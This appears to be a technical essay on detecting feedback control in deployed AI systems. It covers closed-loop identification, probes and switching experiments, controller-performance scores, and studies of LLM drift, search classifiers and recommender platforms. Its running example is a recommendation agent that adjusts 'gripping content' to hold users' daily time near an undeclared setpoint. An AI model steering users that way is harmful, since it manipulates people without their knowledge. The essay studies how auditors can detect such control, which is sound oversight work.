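Kennaway's energy criterion distinguishes a controller from a ball in a bowl, but it is of little use for an app, because the app's users and servers consume energy whether or not anything regulates daily time. A more useful test is whether the restoring push comes through the agent.

Usage records alone can't answer this. Lucente, Baldassarri and colleagues (2022), in *Inference in non-equilibrium systems from incomplete information*, prove a related result in physics. They consider linear systems with bell-curve noise, either passive or driven, for example by heat flowing between two temperatures. If an observer records only one variable, even a driven system's series is statistically the same forwards and backwards in time, as a passive system's would be, so more data of the same kind doesn't help. They suggest either measuring the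 response to a disturbance or combining records made under different conditions, if the observer knows how those conditions affect the system.

A sustained push lets us tell some of the possibilities apart. The table extends the earlier case of a break reminder that lowers usage by one minute a day.

| System | Lasting change in usage, minutes | Lasting change in action |
|---|---|---|
| Habit share 0.9, no agent | −10 | None |
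| Habit share 0.3, no agent | −1.4 | None |
| Habit share 0.9, proportional agent | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| Habit share 0.3, proportional agent whose content has no effect | −1.4 | +1.7 |
| Habit share 0.9, integrating agent | 0 | +2 |

The usage record is enough to identify the integrating agent, and the action record also shows whether an agent is responding. Neither record distinguishes the proportional agent that holds usage steady from the agent whose content has no effect. Full recovery doesn't prove there is a controller, because some systems without one, such as the draining bathtub, also cancel the effect of a lasting change.

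Physiologists have long had a similar dispute about body weight. Some think the brain defends a setpoint using feedback from fat and other tissues. Others think weight drifts to a "settling point" where energy intake and expenditure balance, with no feedback control. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* (Müller, Geisler and colleagues, 2018) reports that observational studies of large populations have not provided consistent evidence of biological control.

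### Comparing the variance with the best a controller could do

Chemical plants have thousands of control loops, and engineers want to identify the poorly performing ones without interrupting production. In 1989, Thomas Harris proposed comparing the variance of y with the lowest variance that any controller could achieve. *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, by Harris and Seppala, explains how to make this comparison from routine records.

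The method relies on the delay in the loop. If an action takes two days to affect usage, no agent can stop today's disturbance from carrying over into tomorrow. That part of the variance is the same under every controller, so an analyst can estimate it while the loop runs:

1. Fit a model that predicts y from its own past.
2. Use it to calculate how a disturbance of size 1 affects y on the same day and on each later day. Call these effects 1, ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on.
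3. Add up the squares of the effects that occur before any action can have an influence, and multiply by the variance of the disturbance. This gives the minimum variance.
4. Divide the minimum variance by the actual variance and subtract the result from 1.

The score is 0 for the best possible control and approaches 1 for very poor control. In the running example, an action affects usage after one day, so only the first effect counts and the minimum variance is 1. With K = 1.2, the actual variance is 1.10 and the score is 0.09. The score is 0 with K = 1.8 and 0.81 with no agent.

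The calculation requires no record of the actions, so an outsider can use it. But Harris designed it for loops that engineers already know exist, and a good score doesn't show that a controller is present. If users had no habits, each day's usage would be an independent random number, and the score would be 0 with no agent. Users with a habit share of 0.3 and no agent would score 0.09, the same as the recommendation agent. A poor score doesn't rule out a controller either, since the agent may respond only weakly.

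The score also depends on knowing the delay. If an analyst wrongly assumed that content takes a week to have an effect, usage with no agent would score 0.23 instead of 0.81 and look well controlled. Harris and Seppala recommend measuring deviations from the setpoint instead of from the average, so that the score reflects any steady error. For the agent with r = 5, this raises the score from 0.09 to 0.38, but an outsider who doesn't know r can only use the average.

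### A restoring force in long conversations?

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) inferred a restoring force in language models from outputs alone. Models tend to stray from their original instructions in long conversations, but the researchers argue that this drift levels off at what they call "context equilibria". At each turn, they measured how far a model's probabilities for the next words diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. In one eight-turn task, the model had to keep rewriting a text in a formal style while the user asked for an increasingly casual one. The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing.

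Dongre and colleagues tested for a restoring force by fitting a straight line to the change in divergence from each turn to the next, as a function of the current divergence. A negative slope means that high values tend to fall and low values tend to rise. All six fitted slopes were negative, which they interpret as a force pulling the model back.

Any series that fluctuates around a fixed average has a negative slope when its changes are plotted against its current values. The slope equals the share of a deviation that carries over to the next turn, minus 1. It would be −0.7 for usage with the recommendation agent and −0.1 without it. For independent random draws, with no force pulling them toward the average, it would be −1, and the fitted line would explain half of the variance in the changes. Two of the reported slopes are −0.96 and −1.05, and in both cases the line explains 49% of the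 variance. One would expect these results if the divergence at each turn were unrelated to the divergence at the turn before.

Another slope, for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders of the instructions, is −2.44. If this estimate were correct, each deviation would change sign and grow by 44% every turn, so the model could never settle at an equilibrium. More likely, the estimate is unreliable because eight turns provide only seven changes. Dongre and colleagues also report that reminders consistently lowered the estimated equilibrium, but the estimate for Llama-3.1-70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

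The study provides evidence that the divergence stayed bounded over these short conversations. Later work is mixed on whether this holds more generally. *AMEL* (2026) tested whether a model's judgments shift after a history of mostly "yes" or mostly "no" verdicts, and found that the effect did not grow as the history lengthened from 5 to 50 turns. But *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Robinette and colleagues in which compliance with instructions kept falling as conversations got longer.

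In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other for 20 turns on 20 controversial topics. The debates began in similar ways, but the final responses formed a separate cluster for each model, and repeated runs ended in comparable regions. When two different models debated, their responses moved toward each other's clusters. If the partner acts as a sustained push, a ball in a bowl and a proportional controller would both show this partial displacement. The responses showed no sign of the full recovery that integral action produces.

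## What do outside disturbances and deliberate probes add?

Passive records often fit both an agent that corrects usage and an agent that reacts to usage without affecting it. Variation from outside the loop can distinguish the two, but what it reveals depends on where it enters. A disturbance on the users' side, such as a reminder to take a break, shows whether the agent reacts to usage. A change in the agent's action that is unrelated to usage shows whether content affects usage. A claim that the agent corrects deviations requires evidence of both effects.

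### Pushing on usage and pushing on the action

Suppose a regulator tosses a coin each day to decide whether the app shows a reminder. Each reminder lowers that day's usage by one minute, and the recommendation agent responds with 1.2 more units of gripping content. About a month of records gives an 80% chance of detecting this response at the usual 5% significance level. The coin toss is unrelated to holidays, news or anything else that might drive both usage and content, so an agent that ignores usage and follows a calendar would not respond to the reminders.

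Running this experiment longer cannot show whether content affects usage, because the action is still −1.2 times usage every day. The rival explanation, in which content has no effect, therefore predicts the same records. Ruling it out requires a change in the action that doesn't depend on usage. If the operator adds one unit of gripping content on a random day, the next day's usage rises by 0.5 minutes if b = 0.5 and stays the same if content has no effect.

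| System | Action's response to an extra minute of usage | Next day's usage after an extra unit of content |
|---|---|---|
| The agent corrects usage | −1.2 | +0.5 |
| The agent reacts, but content has no effect | −1.2 | 0 |
| Content has an effect, but the agent follows a fixed schedule | 0 | +0.5 |
| Holidays drive both content and usage | 0 | 0 |

A probe on the action can sometimes provide both kinds of evidence. If the extra content raises usage by 0.5 minutes, the agent then cuts its content by 0.6 units, which reveals K as well as b. If content has no effect, the probe doesn't change usage and so gives no evidence about the agent's reactions, but the investigator then already knows that the agent isn't correcting anything.

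### How varied a probe has to be

Suppose the operator raises the agent's action by one unit and keeps it there. Usage settles 0.71 minutes higher, and the agent's own reaction cancels 0.86 of the extra unit. The net increase of 0.14 units therefore raises usage by 0.71 minutes, so the long-run effect of content is 5 minutes per unit. This effect equals b/(1 − a), where a is the share of a deviation that habit carries over. Both b = 0.5 with a = 0.9 and b = 2.5 with a = 0.5 would produce it. The day-to-day persistence of usage gives a second equation, a − 1.2b = 0.3, and only the true pair, b = 0.5 and a = 0.9, satisfies both.

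If usage depends on more than one past day, there are more unknowns, so a constant push may no longer be enough and the probe may need a higher order of persistent excitation. A probe falls short of order n if some weighted sum of n successive values, with weights not all zero, is always zero.

| Daily probe | Order | Weighted sum that is always zero |
|---|---|---|
| The same extra unit every day | 1 | Today's value minus yesterday's |
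| +1 and −1 on alternate days | 1 | Today's value plus yesterday's |
| A fixed weekly timetable | At most 7 | Today's value minus last week's |
| A coin toss each day | Every order | None |

Alternating between two settings has no higher an order of excitation than a constant push. If the probe follows a weekly timetable, an analyst could also mistake users' weekly routines for its effect. Choosing the setting each day by coin toss avoids both problems.

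### Direct, indirect and joint methods

Once the action varies independently, the analyst must choose how to handle the feedback in the data. Suppose the probe v has a standard deviation of 1.

In the direct method, the analyst ignores the feedback and predicts usage from past usage and past actions. This gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.5. The method works however complicated the agent is, and it doesn't require a separate record of the probe. But the analyst has to model the rest of the variation in usage correctly. If the prediction leaves out yesterday's usage, the estimated effect of content falls from 0.5 to 0.002, because the agent shows duller content after busy days and busy days tend to follow one another.

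Enqvist's *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems* gives an example with 10,000 samples from a loop whose controller also responds to accumulated past gaps. The estimate was biased when the model's description of the noise was too simple, and accurate when the description was right. A model with 50 past outputs and 100 past inputs also did fairly well without any special description of the noise, so an analyst with plenty of data can reduce the direct method's bias by including many past days.

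The indirect method requires a record of the probe and knowledge of the controller:

1. Measure how usage responds to the probe. Here it rises by 0.5 minutes on the next day and by 0.15 the day after, so b is 0.5 and the loop carries over 0.3 of a deviation.
2. Remove the agent's contribution. With K = 1.2, the habit share is 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

An error in K directly causes an error in the answer. An analyst who believed K was 1.0 would get a habit share of 0.8. Enqvist also warns about controllers that stop responding beyond some limit, because the analyst's formula is wrong whenever the controller reaches that limit.

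The joint input-output method treats usage and the action as two outputs of the same system, and doesn't require K:

1. Measure how usage responds to the probe. A lasting unit raises it by 0.714 minutes.
2. Measure how the total action responds. It rises by 0.143 units, because the agent takes back 0.857.
3. Divide the response of usage by the response of the action to get the long-run effect of content, 5 minutes per unit.
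4. Divide what the agent took back by the rise in usage, 0.857/0.714, to get K = 1.2.

This method suits an outsider, who wants to learn about both the agent and the users. Pelckmans (2010) notes in *System Identification, Lecture 8* that the method recovers both, and lists its computational demands as the drawback. Dividing can also give inaccurate results when the agent cancels most of the probe, because a small error in 0.143 becomes a large error in the result.

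Two-stage estimation is a joint method that avoids the division:

1. Predict the action from present and past values of the probe alone. One unit of probe adds 1 unit to the action that day, then takes away 0.6 and 0.18 on the next two days.
2. Use this prediction to construct a cleaned action series, which contains only the variation that the probe caused.
3. Estimate how usage responds to the cleaned series, as if there were no feedback.

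The cleaned series is unrelated to holidays or news, so an imperfect model of those disturbances does not bias the result. An investigator who wants only b can use an even simpler method, regressing each day's usage on the previous day's recorded probe. In the running example, this gives 0.5 and needs about 12% more data than the direct method.

Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof (2000), in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification*, found that direct, indirect and two-stage methods have the same variance when both the record and the model are large. In all of them, only the part of the action that comes from the probe reduces the error. The methods can differ in practice, and Enqvist describes the indirect and joint methods as typically less accurate than the direct one. Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024), in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*,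 relate the accuracy of all three to how strongly the loop suppresses outside influences. Their analysis covers two independent experiments with the same probe. Repeating a probe helps because its effects recur while the disturbances do not.

### How many probes, or how many controllers?

Most AI systems have more than one way to act on a variable. The recommendation agent might also choose how many notifications to send and whether the next video plays automatically. Gustavsson and colleagues prove a general result for linear systems with n_u actions and n_y monitored variables. If there are as many independent probes as actions, and each probe is varied enough, the loop is identifiable whatever the linear feedback. Without any probe, the system must use several different controllers in turn, and their number r must satisfy

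r ≥ 1 + n_u/n_y

Two controllers are enough for one action and one monitored variable, but three actions and one monitored variable require at least four. The persistence of usage under each controller is the habit share minus the combined effect of three gains, so each controller supplies one equation for four unknowns. The gains must also differ enough between controllers to make the equations independent. Doubling the same gain three times, for example, would reveal nothing about the other two actions.

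An investigator can also combine probes with data from several controllers. With n_v independent probes, the number of controllers r must satisfy r ≥ (n_u + n_y)/(n_v + n_y). When n_u = 3 and n_y = 1, a single probe would reduce the minimum from four controllers to two.

The theorem assumes that the loop contains a delay and that the system spends a substantial share of the time under each controller. It does not limit how many past days can affect usage. This is a great advantage over passive records from a single fixed controller, where identifiability depends on assuming such a limit and on the controller being complex enough relative to it.

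### How long it takes and what it disrupts

An experiment can satisfy the theorem and still take far too long. For a probe with standard deviation σ_v, the estimate of b has a standard error of 1/(σ_v√N) after N days, because the daily disturbance has a variance of 1. As in Granger's test, 80% power at the 5% level requires b to be 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 to reach significance and 0.84 to do so four times out of five), which gives

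N = 2.8² / (b² σ_v²)

With b = 0.5 and σ_v = 0.1, N is 3,136 days. The agent's action varies much more than the probe, with a standard deviation of about 1.26, but nearly all of this variation is a reaction to usage and doesn't help. Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof note that all of it would help if the analyst already knew how the disturbances behave, though they call this case unrealistic. In the running example, an analyst who knew for certain that the habit share was 0.9 would need only about 20 days and no probe.

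Switching controllers is faster. If the operator cuts K from 1.2 to 0.4, the persistence of usage rises from 0.3 to 0.7. The estimate of a persistence p has a variance of about (1 − p²)/N, which is 0.91/N before the switch and 0.51/N after it. The days needed in each period are therefore

N = 2.8² × (0.91 + 0.51) / 0.4² ≈ 70

The change in persistence divided by the change in gain, 0.4/0.8, then gives b = 0.5.

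The table compares several designs. "Extra deviation" is the squared distance of usage from its baseline, summed over the whole experiment, minus what that sum would have been with K = 1.2 and no probe.

| Experiment | Days for 80% power | Typical deviation of usage, minutes | Extra deviation, squared minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of 0.1 | 3,136 | 1.05 | 9 |
| Probe of 1 | 32 | 1.17 | 9 |
| K from 1.2 to 0.4 | 70 + 70 | 1.05, then 1.40 | 60 |
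| K from 1.2 to 2.4 | 40 + 40 | 1.05 in both periods | 0 |
| K = 1.8 and a probe of 0.63 | 80 | 1.05 | 0 |

A small probe causes the same total disruption as a large one but spreads it over more than eight years. An operator who can tolerate somewhat more variation for a month therefore has little reason to choose a small probe.

Weakening the agent is the most disruptive design here because it lets usage drift further from the baseline. Raising K to 2.4 avoids this. The agent then overcorrects, so −0.3 of each deviation carries over instead of 0.3, and usage alternates around the baseline but is no more variable than before. The designs in the last two rows take the same time at the same variance. This agrees with Gustavsson and colleagues, who found that for a system of this form, the best switching design and the best probe are equally informative when both must keep the variance of y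 below the same limit. An experiment with no feedback could not do as well, because switching the agent off would by itself raise the variance to 5.26.

Their rule of thumb is to use feedback to reduce the variance as far as possible, then add a probe until the variance reaches the permitted limit. But finding the gain of 1.8, which makes usage steadiest, requires knowing the users' habits and the effect of content, which the experiment is meant to measure. They suggest starting with a controller that tunes itself.

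Like any comparison of two gains, a switching experiment gives a wrong answer if users' habits change at the same time as the setting. A random probe is already protected against this, and the operator can protect a switching experiment by switching back and forth many times on a random schedule, so that a gradual change in habits affects both settings about equally.

### The test for the controlled variable

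An outsider who cannot touch the agent may still be able to disturb its surroundings. Perceptual control theory, which explains the behaviour of people and animals as control of what they perceive, uses such disturbances in its test for the controlled variable. As *To Mix or Not To Mix* describes it, the investigator proposes a variable that may be under control, disturbs it systematically and watches the response. If the individual removes the effects of the disturbance, this supports the proposal. Otherwise, the investigator tests a different variable.

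Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, demonstrated the idea with three cursors on a screen and one handle. Slow, smooth disturbances pushed each cursor from side to side. The handle moved all three cursors at once, but moved the middle one in the opposite direction. A volunteer chose one cursor and held it still for about a minute while a computer recorded the handle's position 250 times. For the chosen cursor, the handle position typically had a correlation of 0.995 with the invisible disturbance and only about 0.1 with the cursor's position.

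In the experiment, the handle affected every cursor, but the volunteer controlled only one. To hold the middle cursor still, the volunteer has to move the handle to cancel that cursor's disturbance, and the same movements push the other two around. If the three disturbances are unrelated and of equal size, the positions of the other two cursors have twice the variance they would have with the handle still. An investigator can use this difference to find out which of several related variables an AI system controls. For example, showing gripping content might affect a user's daily time, number of sessions and number of advertisements seen. By disturbing each of these separately, the investigator can see which one the system keeps steady and which ones it moves as a side effect.

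Powers also notes that if the disturbance were visible on the screen, a bystander would see the handle follow it closely and might conclude that the volunteer was responding to the disturbance and ignoring the cursor. Similarly, an agent that adds gripping content whenever the app shows a reminder may be responding to lower usage or to the reminder itself. The investigator can check by lowering usage another way, such as paying a random group of volunteers to spend less time in the app. An agent that controls usage should respond with 1.2 units per minute in both cases, while one that detects only the reminders would not respond when payments lower usage.

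In the running example, a lasting push of one minute a day moves usage by 10 minutes without the agent and by only 1.43 minutes with it. About 16 days of data before the push and 16 days after usage settles would be enough to detect the 1.43-minute shift with 80% power.

However, the shift is small only compared with 10, and the experiment doesn't provide that figure, so the rival explanation still fits. Kennaway remarks that in some controlled systems, paradoxically, the sign of a causal link is that an imposed change has no effect on a variable it ought to affect. An investigator can recognise this only by knowing independently what the change ought to do.

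To find out, the investigator might apply the same push to a similar app without an agent, or to this one while the agent is off. Alternatively, they could probe the action to estimate b, then calculate the habit share, 0.3 + 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the uncontrolled response, 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. This estimate is imprecise. With a probe of 1 and a year of records, the habit share has a standard error of about 0.08, and one standard error either way puts the response between about 6 and 43 minutes. Even the low figure is well above 1.43, so in this case the investigator could be fairly confident that the agent is correcting usage.

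According to *Living Control Systems*, a controlled variable "can only be identified by disturbing it". But the disturbance need not be deliberate. A storm that keeps people indoors or a rival app's price cut would work if the investigator has a record of it, knows roughly how large its effect would have been without the agent's control, and has reason to think that the agent did not respond to it through some other variable.

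### Outages, updates and random sampling

The action can also vary without an experiment. In the theorem above, v includes any noise inside the controller, any change in its setpoint and any signal an experimenter adds, and operation without feedback is a special case. Outages, new versions and a model's own random choices can therefore serve as probes if they are independent enough of the disturbances. Pelckmans states the usual requirement that the probe on any day be independent of the disturbances on every day, past and future.

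When an outage stops the agent and the app shows its usual mix of content, K is temporarily zero and 0.9 of a deviation carries over instead of 0.3. An investigator who already has a long record of normal operation would need about 20 separate one-day outages to detect this difference with 80% power.

How to measure an outage's effect depends on what caused it. A power failure in a distant data centre probably has nothing to do with what users were about to do, but if heavy traffic overloads the agent, outages will happen on busy days. Suppose the agent fails on days when usage is three minutes above the baseline, and usage the next day averages 2.7 minutes above it. An investigator should compare this with usage after equally busy days on which the agent was working, which would be 0.9 minutes above the baseline. The outage therefore accounts for only 1.8 minutes, whereas a comparison with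 an ordinary day would attribute all 2.7 to it. Even the comparison with equally busy days fails if the event that caused the traffic, such as an election, continues into the next day. An outage that also makes the app slow or unavailable is no use as a probe, because it affects usage directly.

**Version changes.** Releasing a version with a different gain effectively switches the controller. The switch is informative if the release date had nothing to do with usage, as when the company updates its software on the first Tuesday of every month. It is much less informative if the company releases a new version because usage has been falling, since usage might have recovered anyway and an analyst could mistake that recovery for an effect of the new version. Companies may also change the app's design in the same release, which alters the users' side of the loop as well as the agent's.

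If the company first releases the new version to a random tenth of its users, an investigator can compare the two groups over the same days, so that holidays, news and changes in habits affect both alike. Automatic retraining is a harder case because, when the company retrains the agent each week on recent logs, past usage helps determine the new gain. The change is then part of a slower feedback loop.

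**Random sampling.** Many AI systems choose partly at random, and those random draws don't depend on holidays. Of these sources, sampling is the most convincingly independent, but averaging across users removes most of the variation it creates. Suppose each user's content varies at random with a standard deviation of 1. Across 10,000 users, the average varies with a standard deviation of only 0.01, and an investigator with only daily averages would need more than 800 years to detect b. Individual records preserve the variation. If each user's daily time has a disturbance with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, the investigator needs 12,544 pairs of one day's content and the next day's usage, which 10,000 users would supply within three days.

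An analyst also has to separate the random part of a choice from the part that depends on the user. For example, a system may be more likely to show gripping content to people who are already using the app less. If it logs the probability of each option, the analyst can subtract the expected action from the actual one and keep only the part due to chance. This becomes harder if the system generates several options at random and then shows the one it predicts will hold the user's attention longest, because the final choice then depends on whatever the system has inferred about the user. Finally, the randomness has to affect the relevant feature of the action. If a chatbot varies its wording but always ends with an equally tempting question, the variation can't show what effect such questions have.

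### Probing within limits and in nonlinear loops

An operator may refuse an experiment that could push usage too far. Hu and colleagues address this problem for a loop with a known, fixed controller. The operator sets limits on how much the probe may change y, and at each step an algorithm does the following:

1. It updates its estimate of how the environment responds.
2. It predicts how much of the effect of earlier probes is still present.
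3. It chooses the next probe that should reduce the estimation errors most while keeping the total effect within the limits.

Suppose the probe may never move usage by more than one minute. If a daily coin toss chooses between two fixed values, they must be small enough that a run of identical results stays within this limit. The largest safe values are ±1.4 units, and detecting b then takes about 16 days. An operator who keeps track of the remaining effect of earlier probes can use larger ones. If earlier probes have raised usage by one minute, 0.3 minutes of this will remain tomorrow, so the operator can safely apply −2.6 units to bring the effect to −1 minute. Moving the effect at random between +1 and −1 minute in this way gives the probe a standard deviation of about 2.1 units, which roughly halves the detection time.

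In simulations, the method of Hu and colleagues identified the system accurately while keeping the probe's effect within set limits. Those limits apply only to what the probe adds, so other disturbances may still cause wide swings in usage. The calculation relies on the current estimates, which are least reliable early in the experiment, so a cautious operator would start with smaller probes.

Nonlinear loops need a wider range of probe values. In the earlier example, the agent does nothing until usage is more than two minutes from the baseline. If other disturbances are small, it won't respond to a probe that moves usage by one minute, and the investigator may wrongly conclude that there is no controller. Persistent excitation doesn't prevent this mistake, because it measures how a probe varies over time, not how many different values it takes. A probe set to one of two values by repeated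 coin tosses is persistently exciting of every order, but it can't by itself show whether the effect of content levels off at high doses.

*Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* and its 2026 successor, *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, offer an indirect method to avoid the bias of direct fitting. Their model of the environment combines a copy of the known controller with a neural network. The copy accounts for the controller's reactions, so the network has to learn only how the probe moves y. In the running example, the probe moves y by 0.5 minutes the next day, then by 0.15 and 0.045 minutes on the following two days.

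The successor paper proves that every system the controller can stabilise has exactly one representation of this kind. In its experiments, the method identified unstable systems on which methods without a stability guarantee diverged, and it outperformed direct methods when the probe was weak. The proof that the estimates converge to the truth still covers only linear systems. For nonlinear ones, the 2025 version uses a linear approximation to remove the effect of noise on the controller.

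These methods are more practical for an auditor than for a complete outsider, who has no copy of the controller. An auditor with access to a frozen version of the agent could feed it any sequence of usage figures and observe what it does, without having to write its policy as an equation. The company would still have to let the auditor add a probe to the deployed system.

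## What have studies of working AI systems detected?

Researchers have tested most methods for detecting feedback in prediction and recommendation systems either on simulations or on real records to which they added feedback themselves. None of these studies has shown, from passive records alone, that a deployed AI system was holding a variable near an undeclared setpoint. The studies show which of the four claims (reaction, influence, opposition and adaptation) each kind of evidence can support. A few systems with declared targets could be used to test future detectors.

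### Adding noise to a search engine's predictions

*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) presents a test for feedback loops. In their reply to reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the researchers described a case at a search company. An advertising team had a classifier that judged whether an advertisement, paired with a search, had a property such as "shoppiness". Other teams wanted to use its output when deciding how to display advertisements, and the advertising team feared that this would create a feedback loop. For example, suppose the classifier treats frequent clicks as a sign of shoppiness. If another team adds seller ratings to shoppy advertisements and the ratings attract clicks, the classifier will score those advertisements as even shoppier next time.

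Switching a classifier off is often impractical because other software depends on it. The test instead adds a small random number to each prediction before the system publishes it, then checks whether the next prediction changes. If feedback is linear,

p(t+1) = p₀(t+1) + β (p(t) + ν(t))

where p is the prediction that the model computes, ν is the added noise, and p₀ is what the model would have computed if it had never published anything. The estimate of β is the covariance of p(t+1) and ν(t), divided by the variance of ν(t). The noise is independent of everything else, so only feedback can connect it to the next prediction.

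The same test would work on the recommendation agent in the running example, with the agent's action in place of the prediction. As with the earlier probes, one extra unit of gripping content changes the agent's next action by −bK, so the regression returns −0.6. The estimate is negative for opposing feedback, positive for a self-reinforcing loop, and zero if either K or b is zero. A clearly negative estimate is therefore evidence that the agent reacts to what it observes, influences it, and opposes changes in it. The agent's records can't provide that evidence without added noise.

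The regression doesn't require a record of usage, or even a guess about which variable the agent monitors. But it can't identify that variable, because an agent that controlled the number of sessions instead of daily time could produce the same negative slope.

Wager and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate equals the variance of the next prediction divided by nσ², where n is the number of predictions and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Analysts can reduce this variance by first working out how much of the next prediction they could have forecast from the current one. Even so, the recommendation agent would need as many days as with an ordinary probe of the same size. A search engine makes predictions for many thousands of advertisements at once, so a single period may be enough.

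For nonlinear feedback, the test has three steps:

1. Publish each prediction with its noise added.
2. Fit a curve that forecasts the next prediction from the current one, and subtract the forecast. This removes trends and any natural return to average.
3. Find the feedback curve f that best explains the remainder. The explanatory variable is the difference between f at the noisy prediction and the average of f over all the noise that the system might have added.

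The third step uses only differences in f, so it recovers the shape of the curve but not its height. If a loop corrects deviations from a setpoint r according to f(p) = −k(p − r), changing r only shifts the curve up or down, so the analyst can estimate k but not r.

In a pilot study, Wager and colleagues took about 100,000 records from the logs of a classifier in use at a search engine. They used half to fit the classifier and half to simulate feedback over five periods, with noise of 0.1 on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the predicted odds). They created the feedback with about half a dozen artificial rules, each of which raised an input by a random amount if that input was already high and the published prediction was positive. The method recovered the approximate shape of the feedback, although these rules violated its assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction.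 However, the researchers specified in advance where to expect a sudden jump in the curve, which someone looking for an unknown controller could not do.

The pilot recovered self-reinforcing feedback that the researchers had added themselves. It did not detect a loop that the live system had created or test the method on a correcting loop. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that the paper never stated how much the classifier's predictions varied naturally, so readers could not tell whether noise of 0.1 was small. Wager and colleagues replied that the company would not allow more detail because spammers could exploit it.

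The version with appendices, *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013), partly fills this gap with six simulations of 100,000 pairs of predictions each. The natural noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the added noise 0.25. The method accurately recovered all six feedback curves, including a flat one with no feedback. The variance formula implies a standard error of only about 0.01 for a linear slope in data of this size.

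### Replacing predictions with a fixed pattern

More than ten years later, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2025) reported in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that they still knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected a model's predictions changing its later data. They built a detector for this effect but had no confirmed real case to test it on, so they tested it on artificial data and on three real datasets to which they added feedback.

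The detector temporarily replaces the model's predictions with its own. It divides the range of one input into bands, predicts class 1 for some bands and class 0 for the others, and swaps these predictions at regular intervals, by default every 1,000 cases. If a prediction attracts more cases of the same kind, a band should fill up while its cases receive that prediction and stop filling after the swap. The detector compares the first and last 100 cases in each interval to see whether this happens.

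In the simulations, the detector worked better with longer intervals and stronger feedback. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs without feedback. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this rate low, but they had set the significance threshold at 1%. On the real datasets with added feedback, the detector almost always found the feedback in the water-quality and loan-approval data unless it was very weak. It failed completely on the credit-card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class.

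They also tested two standard detectors for changes in a data stream. One, ADWIN, reliably detected feedback when the classifier it monitored was causing it, but it can't distinguish feedback from other causes of change. The other, DDM, detected nothing because it raises an alarm only when a model's errors increase, and feedback can make a model more accurate by changing the world to match its predictions.

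The new detector lost power when an ordinary classifier handled some of the cases and quickly pushed the data into a stable state. Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that a detector has to catch the feedback before the data stabilize. A working controller keeps its variable near a stable level most of the time, so a method that looks for lasting shifts might find little. Noise regression avoids this problem because the controller reacts to the small changes that the noise causes.

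A positive result from this detector is evidence only of influence. The test can't show that the model would have responded to the changes, because the model's own reactions play no part in the predictions while the fixed pattern is in place. The test also requires the operator to deliberately misclassify some cases, which Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge may be infeasible or unethical.

### Estimating a platform's influence without an experiment

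In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked when an auditor could measure a platform's influence without running an experiment. They treated the platform as a controller and defined the "steerability of consumption" as the difference in users' average consumption if the platform took one action instead of another at the previous step. For the recommendation agent, this is b times the difference in gripping content between the two actions.

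Their model has the same form as the running example, except that the platform's action can also depend on its own previous action:

y(t) = f(y(t−1)) + g(u(t−1)) + e(t)

u(t) = h(y(t)) + m(u(t−1))

The functions f, g, h and m may be nonlinear. In this model, passive records determine the platform's influence under the following assumptions:

- Users and platform respond directly only to the most recent step.
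- The effects of past consumption and past actions add up.
- The disturbances e are independent of one another.
- At each of the two steps before the one being predicted, a disturbance could have pushed consumption to any level.
- The platform is "responsive", which means that changes in consumption affect not only its current action but also, through m, the next one.

The last assumption allows the platform to be completely deterministic. Suppose the recommendation agent adjusts its content gradually, so that u(t) = −1.2 y(t) + 0.5 u(t−1). Usage is exactly at the baseline on two days, but it was two minutes above the baseline the day before the first and two minutes below it the day before the second. If the agent's action just before each of those earlier days was zero, its actions on them were −2.4 and +2.4, and half of each carries over. The two days therefore have the same usage but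 actions of −1.2 and +1.2. If usage on the following days differs by 1.2 minutes on average, b must be 1.2 / 2.4 = 0.5.

The original agent has no such memory, so equal usage always means equal action and the comparison is impossible. This agrees with the condition that Gevers and colleagues derived for passive records, which the gradual agent meets because its behavior depends on its own past actions as far back as the environment's does. Learning systems may often behave like the gradual agent. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a recommender that learns from clicks in small steps, setting the number of advertisements it shows to a weighted mix of the previous number and the latest count of clicks.

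The method also shares a weakness with other passive methods. Users whose habits depended on every earlier day, with gradually fading weights, could produce the same records even if the content had no effect. Cheng and colleagues defend the assumption of short memory by arguing that few long-range effects matter and that analysts can include lasting habits among the recorded variables. They also argue that platforms respond mostly to the recent past because platforms constantly retrain their models. An outsider would struggle to check either claim or to confirm that the platform is responsive, since confirming that requires knowing how the platform is designed.

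In the 2024 conference version, Cheng and colleagues show that a single disturbance is not enough in general, but can be in a linear system if the analyst observes more steps. They also analyse two estimators. The first, the adjustment formula, groups the records by past consumption, compares outcomes after different actions within each group, and averages over the groups. It cannot be computed when some action never occurs in one of the groups.

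The second is a two-stage regression. For the gradual agent, starting from zero usage and zero action, it works as follows:

1. Regress the first day's action on the first day's usage, which gives the agent's reaction, −1.2.
2. Regress the second day's usage on the first day's, which gives the share that carries over, 0.3.
3. Use these numbers to subtract the expected part of the second day's action and of the third day's usage. Regressing what is left of usage on what is left of the action gives b = 0.5.

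The researchers set out to measure influence, but the first step of their method also estimates reaction. If the assumptions hold, an investigator could combine the two estimates to test for opposition.

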